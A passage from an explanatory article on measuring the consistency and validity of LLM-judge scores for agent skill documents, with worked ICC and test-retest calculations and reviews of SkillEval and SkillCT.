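| Explicit inputs and outputs | Replaced formats, fields and units with general wording | 0.72 |
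| Guidance on failures | Deleted warnings and recovery advice | 0.89 |

The average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.640 for a simple classifier that used 61 features of the document's structure and 0.543 for one that used only length. The hidden states therefore contain information about these properties that a count of headings or words misses. A stock phrase such as "use this when" might be enough to explain the perfect result for occasions for use, because AUROC was already 1.00 at the fourth layer, the earliest one tested, where a model has done little processing beyond the wording itself.

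SkillEval does better when it compares a skill with a weakened version of itself, putting 96.9 percent of those pairs in the right order. Ranking by length alone ordered 79.5 percent of them correctly, so the weakened versions must have differed from the originals in length fairly consistently, despite attempts to match their lengths.

Structure and length are weak baselines, and SkillEval was not compared with a prompted judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, using answers to mathematics and science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of small models to reproduce the scores that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, gave for qualities such as logic and fluency. The classifiers came much closer to DeepSeek's scores than the same small models did when asked for a score directly. The comparison favored the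 classifiers, because only they had been trained on DeepSeek's scores. A classifier trained this way will also learn to score as harshly or leniently as DeepSeek does.

SkillEval's scores depend only moderately on the model that reads the documents. Scores correlated at 0.95 between two Qwen models, 0.91 between two Llama models, and 0.81 to 0.85 across the two families. These correlations are probably too high, because they cover all 1,647 documents, including those that defined the directions, and because mixing good skills with damaged ones raises a correlation just as it raises an ICC.

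### Exact repetition with the wrong labels

The researchers scored 258 document-property pairs five times each, and each pair got the same score every time. This is almost certain when the model and software stay the same, because SkillEval doesn't sample randomly or write reasoning that could vary.

As a harder test, the researchers changed the formatting of copies without changing the content, altering blank lines in one set and list markers or heading styles in another. For every property, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at least 0.977. Even so, altering blank lines reversed the order of up to 5 percent of the compared pairs, depending on the property.

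Another SkillEval experiment shows that scores can repeat exactly without distinguishing good skills from weak ones. For each task in the training data, the researchers randomly kept or swapped the labels "good" and "weak". They then computed new directions from the shuffled labels and tested them on correctly labelled validation skills. Over 500 rounds, the average AUROC was 0.492, about the same as guessing.

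Each of those 500 shuffled directions is as fixed as the real one, so its scores are just as repeatable. In the example with two numbers, swapping the labels of the first and third pairs gives the direction (−0.93, −0.37), and the new skill scores −8.4 before the last step every time the calculation is repeated. The middle 95 percent of the shuffled directions had AUROCs from 0.196 to 0.795. A direction at the bottom of that range would rank a weak skill above a good one about four times in five and still give the same scores every time, so perfect repeatability is not evidence that a score means anything.

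The average of 0.492 is weak evidence that the correct labels mattered. If a coin toss decided each swap, every set of labels was as likely as its opposite. Opposite labels give opposite directions, whose AUROCs add up to 1, so the average would be close to 0.5 whether or not the method worked. The spread is more informative, because at most one shuffled direction in forty scored above 0.795, while the correct labels gave 0.866. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain SkillEval's result.

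### Testing the correlation of 0.78

To test whether the scores predict how skills affect agents' performance, the researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.5 on SkillsBench, three times on each task with skills and three times without. For each of five properties, they fitted a straight line to predict the gain in pass rate from the score. The correlation between predicted and actual gains ranged from 0.779 to 0.787. The researchers left out the property of having clear occasions for use, which has less to do with how well an agent carries out a task.

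According to its appendix, SkillEval fitted the lines on training skills and calculated the correlations on validation skills, with no task in both groups, so the 0.78 comes from data that was not used to fit the line. But SkillEval does not report how many skills this analysis included. With 20 skills, a correlation of 0.78 would have a 95 percent interval of about 0.52 to 0.91, and with 100 skills about 0.69 to 0.85. If several versions of one skill were tested on the same task, the uncertainty would be larger than these intervals show.

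The gains are also hard to attribute to single skills. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 232 skills across the 87 SkillsBench tasks in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. Only 23 tasks came with a single skill, so a gain on any of the other 64 reflects the combined effect of that task's skills.

Five different properties have almost the same correlation with gains, which is odd because the scores for technical detail separate good skills from weak ones almost perfectly and the scores for workflow do so poorly. One possible reason is that all five scores reflect whether a skill is damaged or intact. Damaged skills score low and help little, while intact ones score high and help more. That difference alone can produce a strong correlation, even if the scores don't show which of two intact skills is better.

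That contrast cannot fully explain the workflow figure, at least if the skills resembled those in the validation set. In that set, the average workflow scores of good and weak skills were only 0.75 standard deviations apart. With groups of equal size, that gap alone could produce a correlation of at most about 0.38.

Just as puzzling, the correlation fell to 0.716 when the researchers used all the properties together. If the five scores had each correlated at 0.78 with the gains of the same skills, even their plain average would have done at least as well. Either the five figures come from different sets of skills, or the combined fit worked badly on new skills, as often happens when there are few examples to learn from. The 0.78 figure is promising, but nobody can fully explain it until someone repeats the analysis and states the number of skills used.

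### Damaged skills and ordinary ones

Kevin and colleagues tested ordinary skills in ACES, and neither a judge's score nor a structural score visibly correlated with lift. The two results may both be right, because the collections of skills were so different. SkillEval's included skills that researchers had damaged on purpose. The benchmark also favoured skills that make a difference. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes rejecting tasks if the researchers measured no difference between agents with skills and agents without them.

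A correlation of 0.78 in a varied collection would fall to about 0.53 in one whose scores varied half as much, and to 0.30 in one whose scores varied a quarter as much. If lift in the ACES data has a reliability of 0.4, the highest correlation that fits those data for the judge is about 0.36. A narrow range could explain the whole difference only if the scores of ordinary skills varied less than a third as much as those in SkillEval's collection. That is possible, but the scorers also differed. Running SkillEval on the ACES skills would show how much of the gap comes from the skills and how much from the scorer.

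SkillEval may be more useful for improving one skill than for choosing between unrelated ones, because it ranks versions of the same skill accurately. In a revision experiment on SkillsBench tasks, the average result was 18.6 percent with the original skills, 38.3 percent after a language model revised them without seeing any scores, and 48.1 percent when the model could also see SkillEval's diagnosis. The researchers emphasise the total gain of 29.5 points, but two thirds of it came from revision alone, so the remaining 9.8 points are the better estimate of what the scores added.

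### One skill on different tasks

No score based only on a skill's text can show how the skill's effect differs from task to task, and in SkillEval's data that difference is sometimes large. SkillEval examined human-written skills that appear, word for word, as the only available skill in several SkillsBench tasks. A spreadsheet skill made almost no difference on some tasks and a large one on others, such as calculating a weighted GDP figure. The gap between its best and worst tasks was 66.7 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points for a skill about planning problems.

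Luck in a few runs probably doesn't explain the larger gap of 7.4 points. A pass rate over three runs can only change in steps of 33.3 points, so the gap must come from an average over many more runs. It would be consistent with three runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and harness that Li and colleagues tested.

The spreadsheet skill has the same score for every task. If its true gains range from 0 to 66.7 points across tasks, the single prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 33.3, which is off by 33.3 points at both extremes. At best, a document score can predict a skill's average gain over some set of tasks.

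A skill's effect also depends on the agent using it. Cheng and colleagues tried the same skills with nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. That count is probably too high, because with three runs per condition a single lucky run can look like a gain or a loss. But the results on one task, which involved scheduling exams, are hard to attribute to luck. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex succeeded in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The skills recommended a demanding mathematical method, and in one of those runs the model spent its time debugging it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs with the same skills, once by switching to a simpler method when the recommended one failed.

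*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in short rules that agents had learned from experience. The researchers switched rules on and off at random and compared an agent's success on 15 tasks with and without each one. Many rules helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so their effects cancelled out in the average. Each estimate of one rule's effect on one task had a standard error of up to 0.29, so some of these reversals must be noise. But the estimates can't be pure noise, because most of the method's improvement came from using them to leave out rules that seemed likely to hurt on a new task.

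A score that takes the task into account avoids part of the problem. For the 23 tasks with a single skill, Cheng and colleagues found five alternatives each in public libraries. Claude Opus 4.6 first ranked them by relevance. It then listed the operations that each task required and judged whether the skill fully supported each one, partly supported it, offered nothing, or conflicted with the task:

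match = (full + 0.5 × partial − conflicting) / number of operations

For a task that involved cleaning laboratory data, the skill with the highest relevance ranking could convert medical units only if the agent already knew which units the data used. The new ranking placed a skill that also covered incomplete records and suspicious values higher. Across three combinations of model and harness, choosing skills by operations instead of relevance raised the pass rate by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. Each combination had 69 runs, so the gains are only three or four extra successes per combination, which could easily be chance.

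### SkillCT and scores borrowed from similar skills

SkillCT, a scale by Sun and colleagues, has nine parts. Only the three text-based parts are repeatable by construction, because they apply fixed rules. The first, structural completeness, is a checklist of 13 items worth 20 points in total. For example, a description of more than ten characters earns 2.5 points, a mention of constraints earns 2, and a mention of error handling earns 1.5. The rules check whether these items are present, not whether they are correct. The second part, conciseness, combines measures of length, repetition, variety and empty lines.

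The third part measures how well the description matches the instructions, mostly by counting shared words:

consistency = 0.30 × keywords + 0.30 × text similarity + 0.20 × word pairs + 0.10 × headings + 0.10 × overall overlap

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A description containing the phrase "convert spreadsheets" would lose points if the instructions used "transforming workbooks" instead. Three people who rated 140 of the skills gave them an average of 0.919 for consistency, while the average under the rules was 0.567. Sun and colleagues explain that people were satisfied if the description broadly conveyed the task. For structural completeness, the averages were almost equal, at 0.814 and 0.806. The two sets of scores could still differ on individual skills, and the study doesn't report how well they correlate.

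Scoring skills against a long list of desirable contents may also reward the wrong documents. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 percentage points and tasks with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. Each group contained different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but the result doesn't support the idea that more complete documents help more.

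To estimate the other six parts for a new skill without trial runs or human ratings, SkillCT finds the eight skills with the most similar wording among those it has already assessed, and averages their scores, giving more weight to closer matches:

estimate = Σ (similarity × score) / Σ similarity

With two neighbours instead of eight, similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 and scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would give a skill score of (0.54 + 0.14) / 0.8 = 0.85. The calculation gives the same result every time if the reference library stays the same. Adding a closer match to the library can change the score of an unchanged skill.

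Sun and colleagues tested the estimates by setting aside 820 of the 4,098 assessed skills and predicting the scores of those 820 from the rest. The table compares the root-mean-square error of the estimates with the standard deviation of the real scores in the full collection.

| Part of the scale | Standard deviation of real scores | Typical error of estimates | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour across models | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.25 |
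| Similar behaviour when the request is reworded | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.34 |
| Handling of unsuitable requests | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.29 |
| Actions that fit the stated aim | 0.154 | 0.134 | 0.57 |
| Sensible scope | 0.193 | 0.174 | 0.52 |

The real scores are so close together that small errors are easy to achieve, so the errors are weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' view that the estimates approximate the full assessment. Giving every skill the average score would produce a typical error about equal to the standard deviation, and for three of the six parts the estimates were barely better than that, if at all. The correlations averaged 0.438, compared with 0.165 for a method that gave each skill the average of its category, so similar wording carries some information about quality.

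In the same study, agreement was much higher for categories of skills. When Sun and colleagues changed the models used in the assessment, the rank correlation between the overall scores of 14 categories averaged 0.99. Each category score averages at least 268 skills, which hides most of the disagreement about individual ones. The three rule-based parts were also identical whichever models were used, which raised agreement further.

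A more basic weakness is that the borrowed scores can be unaffected by a serious fault in a single new skill. If someone copies a good skill and changes one command so that it deletes the wrong files, the wording barely changes, so the closest matches and the estimates for all six parts stay the same.

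## A test-retest check worked through with numbers

Anyone who can send text to a judge can measure how consistent its scores are. In this invented example, a judge grades each of five skills four times on a scale from 0 to 100, using the same prompt and settings in a new conversation each time.

| Skill | Grading 1 | Grading 2 | Grading 3 | Grading 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 78 | 85 | 79 | 81 |
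| B | 80 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 77 | 83 | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| D | 72 | 78 | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| E | 84 | 88 | 82 | 82 | 84 |

A leads D by 10 points in the first grading, but the two tie at 78 in the second. Someone who graded each skill only once could have concluded either that A was clearly better or that the two were equal.

### From twenty grades to a reliability

A's grades differ from its average by 1, −3, 4 and −2, and the squares of those differences add up to 30. The sums for the other four skills are 32, 20, 20 and 24, which brings the total to 126. Each skill's four differences must add up to zero, so only three are independent, which makes 15 across the five skills. Dividing 126 by 15 gives a within-skill mean square of 8.4. Its square root, 2.9 points, is the noise, or the standard deviation of repeated grades of one skill.

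The skills' averages differ from the overall average of 80 by 1, 0, 0, −5 and 4, and the squares of these differences add up to 42. Multiplying that sum by the number of gradings, 4, and dividing by one less than the number of skills, also 4, gives a between-skill mean square of 42.

Some of that 42 is also noise, since five equally good skills would still get slightly different averages by luck. The standard formula for the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, set out, allows for this. With B for the between-skill mean square, W for the within-skill one and k for the number of gradings per skill,

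ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W) = (42 − 8.4) / (42 + 3 × 8.4) = 0.50

Differences between the skills therefore account for half (0.5) of the variation in single grades, and noise accounts for the rest. That is a little worse than the 0.58 Yagubyan measured for GPT-4o-mini.

This formula treats the four gradings as interchangeable, which would be wrong if the judge had become more lenient partway through. To check for that, *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating two other versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a shift between rounds as error, and the consistency version ignores it. If the consistency version is clearly higher, the rounds differ systematically. Here the original formula and the absolute-agreement version both give 0.50, and the consistency version gives 0.53. The second round averaged 82.2 and the others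 between 79.0 and 79.6, a gap small enough to be chance. Anyone who calculates several versions should report them all, because *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* warns that publishing only the largest is misleading.

### Which skills differ

The difference between two grades contains noise from both, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of one grade. About 95 percent of differences between two gradings of the same text fall within 1.96 of those standard deviations. The smallest detectable difference is therefore

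1.96 × √2 × 2.9 = 8.0 points

Medical researchers use the same rule. *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography* applies it to eye scans, and *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* uses it to judge whether a patient's answers have really changed.

Averaging helps. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of four gradings as

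4 × 0.50 / (1 + 3 × 0.50) = 0.80

The average has half the noise of a single grade, so the smallest detectable difference falls to 4.02 points. D's average is at least 5 points below every other skill's, so those differences are detectable. The differences among A, B, C and E are too small to detect, including E's 4-point lead over B and C.

The 4-point threshold suits a comparison planned in advance. A person who looks through all ten pairs for large gaps has ten chances to mistake noise for a real difference. Tukey's method, a standard correction for this, raises the threshold to about 6.3 points, and only the 9-point gap between D and E exceeds it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of only 2 points between two chosen skills, the author would need about 33 gradings of each. Even then, the result would show only that this judge scores the two skills differently.

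### Why five skills are too few

An ICC from five skills is very uncertain. Mondal and colleagues describe an interval based on the ratio F = B/W, which is 5 here. The lower limit is

(F/c − 1) / (F/c + k − 1)

where c is a value from a standard statistical table, 3.80 for five skills and four gradings. This gives 0.07. The upper limit uses the same formula with c = 0.116 and comes to 0.91. The judge's reliability could be anywhere from almost worthless to excellent. By contrast, in Mondal and colleagues' example of 85 people whose blood pressure one observer measured three times, the ICC was 0.962 and the interval ran only from 0.945 to 0.974.

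They also give a formula for the number of texts needed to reach an interval of width w around an expected ICC of r:

n = 1 + 8 × 1.96² × [(1 − r)(1 + (k − 1)r)]² / (k(k − 1)w²)

For an ICC of 0.5, four gradings per skill and a width of 0.2, n is about 100 skills, or 400 gradings. If the expected ICC is 0.8, about 31 skills are enough. Adding skills is more efficient than grading each skill more often. With ten gradings per skill, an ICC of 0.5 would still require about 66 skills, and the total would rise to 660 gradings.

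Most authors don't have 100 skills, but they can still estimate the noise. The twenty grades in the example give a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 4.5 points for the within-skill standard deviation, so the smallest detectable difference between single grades is probably between 6 and 12 points. An author with only one skill could estimate that standard deviation by having the judge grade the skill twenty times. Unlike the ICC, this estimate doesn't depend on how much the skills in a collection differ in quality, although a judge may be noisier on some skills than on others.

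### Scores near a pass mark

Suppose a company requires a score of at least 80, and a skill would average 83 over many gradings. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.9, about 15 percent of single gradings will fall below 80 and block the skill. An average of four gradings would fall below 80 only about 2 percent of the time.

Errors in the other direction are easier to exploit. A skill with a long-run average of 78 passes about 25 percent of single gradings, so an author who can submit it unchanged three times has a 57 percent chance of passing at least once.

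Choosing the best of several scores has a similar effect. For every skill in the table, the highest of the four grades is 3 or 4 points above the average. Tessl's rewriting command makes three new versions by default and keeps the highest-scoring one. With noise like this, the score would rise by about 3 points on average even if none of the rewrites changed the skill's quality. Grading the chosen version again and reporting only the new score removes this bias.

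### Improvement without an edit

A very low score is usually a combination of low quality and bad luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. This is regression to the mean. If a collection averages 80 and single grades have a reliability of 0.5, the expected score when a skill that got 70 is graded again is

80 + 0.5 × (70 − 80) = 75

The skill gains 5 points on average without any edit. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, its new score will be higher than 70 about 92 percent of the time. A skill that scored 90 will drop to 85 on average, which might look like damage. Selecting skills by their average over four gradings shrinks the effect, because reliability is then 0.8 and a skill that averaged 70 would be expected to score 72 when graded again.

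An author who edits only the lowest-scoring skills will therefore see most of their scores rise whether or not the edits help. One remedy is to grade the skills twice before editing, use the first score to choose which ones to edit, and measure improvement against the second. Another is to leave some low-scoring skills unedited and grade them again alongside the edited ones.

Sunkavalli used the first remedy in the essay audit. The judges scored the fifth of the Brazilian essays with the lowest human marks an average of 62 points higher than people did, and the fifth with the highest human marks 216 points lower. Judges that avoid extreme scores would produce that pattern, but so would luck in the human marks. The English essays had two raters, so Sunkavalli sorted them by one rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets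 of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

Studies in which models regrade revised writing show why a comparison group matters. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a model scored students' drafts before and after revision, and the average rose from 48 to 68 percent. Regression to the mean cannot explain the rise, because the average covers the whole class and regression affects only groups selected for their scores. But students would probably improve somewhat with any feedback. The study could isolate the AI's contribution because it randomly assigned students to two groups.

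*FeedEval* (2026) tested whether a judge can identify useful advice. Small language models revised essays using feedback that GPT-5.1 had rated high or low, and an automated scorer graded the essays before and after. Feedback that GPT-5.1 rated highly did not consistently lead to larger gains. An author who followed the judge's advice and saw the score rise could have missed this, because detecting it requires a comparison with revisions based on advice the judge rated poorly.

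### Further checks

Grading the same item repeatedly measures only how much its score varies. SkillEval used shuffled labels to show that a score can repeat exactly and still mean nothing, so a steady score needs other tests to establish that it is meaningful.

**Fresh sessions and shuffled order.** A judge may not grade a text independently if its earlier score is in the context. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score the same 20 answers from 0 to 5 in every condition. In one condition, the prompt presented the answer as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this information. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, equivalent to 14 points out of 100, and 0.41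 for GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

In the case Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, telling the judge to disregard the information did not shrink the effect, and neither did asking it to reason first. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the old score may not account for the whole drop. An author who pastes a revised skill into the same chat could therefore get a low score even if the skill has improved. When a judge grades several skills in one conversation, their order can also affect the scores, and shuffling it between rounds will show whether it does.

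Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change it when an edit alters that quality. They call the two success rates invariance and sensitivity. A judge that gives every text an 80 has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its score after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Both judges are useless, but each would get 0.5 if the two rates were averaged, so anyone who runs these tests should report the rates separately.

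For a skill, a harmless edit might change blank lines or swap a few words for exact synonyms. A damaging edit might replace a correct command with a wrong one, delete the condition for a risky step, or remove the error-recovery instructions. With the noise in the example and four gradings of each version, harmless edits should rarely move the average score by more than 4 points, and seriously damaging edits should lower it by more than that.

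The damaged copy should be about as long as the original, or the judge may be reacting to length. Chen and colleagues found that simple programs using only surface features could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public test sets. One of those sets was designed to remove the influence of length by ensuring that the better answer was never longer than the worse one, so choosing the shorter answer was correct 59.7 percent of the time.

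Grading the same skills from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 100 shows whether their order depends on the scale. If the order stays the same but the scores differ after conversion to a common scale, a cutoff from one scale won't work on the other. When Choi and colleagues compared scales for grading chatbot conversations, five-point scores were somewhat more reliable than three-point scores, but seven points brought no consistent further improvement.

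Choi and colleagues also made trivial changes to the grading prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. They measured how much these changes affected the range of quality that each score covered, and treated variation below 10 percent as acceptable. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, the variation was 6 percent for GPT-4o and 60 percent for GPT-4o-mini. More detailed instructions usually helped, but asking for reasoning as well had mixed effects. For ratings of how natural a conversation sounded, it cut GPT-4o's variation from 10 to 1 percent but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 21 to 47 percent.

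A fuller rewording amounts to a new test, as with the reworded English rubric that changed the judges' order of severity in Sunkavalli's audit.

Suppose a second judge gives each of the five skills exactly 10 points less than the averages in the table. The consistency version of the ICC would be 1.0, because the judges agree on the gaps between skills, but the absolute-agreement version would be only 0.17. Someone choosing the best skill could use either judge, but a company with a pass mark of 80 would accept four of the skills with the first judge and none with the second. Both versions suit cases where the same judges grade every text. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* explains that these cases call for a different model from repeated gradings by one judge.

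In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) used both versions of the ICC to compare four LLM judges with human experts on responses to people seeking counselling. The judges generally scored too high. Agreement was strong for how much guidance a response gave, less certain for empathy, and in some cases unreliable for safety. The researchers recommend further validation when an ICC is high but its interval is wide, and that advice would apply to any promising result from five skills.

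A new version of the same model also counts as a different judge. Zhang and Yang recommend testing it on a fixed set of texts before using its scores. If it has only become stricter or more lenient, correcting its scores is enough. If it ranks the texts in a different order, the old texts need new grades. If it no longer separates good texts from bad ones, nobody should use its scores.

Of these checks, only running the prompt or skill and measuring the results can show that a higher score leads to better work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a judge's criticism to guide revisions of models' answers, then measured the results with a program that checked whether the answers met fixed requirements. When the judge was not given the requirements, the revisions made the results worse by about 0.08 in each of two repeat runs. When it was given them, Claude Haiku's criticism improved the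 results on all three test sets, by 0.06 to 0.16, but Gemini's did not reliably help. A judge grading a skill may have a similar problem if it isn't given the tasks the agent will face.

The equivalent test for a skill is to have an agent do the same tasks with the original version and with the revised one. If the score rises but the agent's results don't improve, the edit improved only the qualities the judge scores.

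### Separating the sources of error

Running these checks one at a time shows whether each source of error exists. Generalizability theory, which Sunkavalli applied to the essay scores, estimates how large each source is and predicts which design would reduce total error most. It requires several judges to each grade the same texts several times.

Stanford AIMS Lab explains how to plan a study with these estimates. Averaging over several judges divides the variance due to judges by the number of judges, while averaging over repeats divides only the repeat variance. Applying this to Sunkavalli's figures for essays on the same topic gives the reliabilities below. The last column is lower because it counts differences in how severely judges score, which matter when someone uses the score itself but cancel out when the same judges rank all the essays.

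| Design | Reliability of the ranking | Reliability of the score itself |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one grading | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One judge, four gradings | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Four judges, one grading each | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Scoring an essay once with each of four judges helps far more than scoring it four times with one judge, though both take four calls. The advantage would be smaller in a collection where repeat scores varied more and judges agreed better.

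Item response theory separates a text's quality from the way a judge uses the scale. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the chance that a text gets a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − t_k)))

Here q is the quality of the text, t_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50 percent chance of giving a score of k or more, and a is how sharply the judge distinguishes between texts near that point. Suppose a skill has a quality of 0.5 and a is 2. A judge whose threshold for a score of 4 is 0 will give the skill at least a 4 about 73 percent of the time. A stricter judge, with a threshold of 0.5, will do so only 50 percent of the time. In this model, the gap comes from the judges' thresholds, and the skill has a single quality estimate. The step from 3 to 4 also doesn't have to represent the same improvement as the step from 4 to 5.

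Both methods need far more data than twenty grades. They also can't detect a bias that all the judges share, so if every judge overrates polished prose, the calculations will count polish as quality.

### What each result allows someone to conclude

The thresholds in this table come from the invented example, so a real test would need its own.

| Check | Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
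| Repeated grading | Two averages of four differ by less than 4 points | The judge has not shown a difference between the skills |
| Repeated grading | Two averages of four, chosen in advance, differ by more than 4 points | This judge scores the skills differently |
| Fresh sessions, shuffled order | Scores shift | Earlier scores or texts influence the judge |
| Harmless edits | Scores move by more than the noise | The judge responds to form as well as content |
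| Deliberate damage | Scores stay the same | The judge misses that kind of fault, however steady it is |
| Deliberate damage | Scores fall, and harmless edits have no effect | The judge can detect that kind of fault |
| Different scale or reworded instructions | The order holds but the scores shift | Rankings carry over, but pass marks don't |
| Another judge | The order changes | The ranking depends on the choice of judge |
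| Edited and unedited skills graded again | Both groups gain equally | The gain is no evidence that the edits helped |
| Running the skills | Higher-scoring skills produce better results | The score is useful for similar tasks and agents |

A published score should come with the exact version of the judge, the date, the scale, the grading instructions, the number of gradings and how much they varied. It should also come with a statement of whether anyone has tested the skill on real tasks. For skill A, the registry entry could read: "This skill scored 81 out of 100, the average of four separate gradings, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Gaps of less than 4 points between skills graded this way may be noise. No one has tested an agent with this skill."
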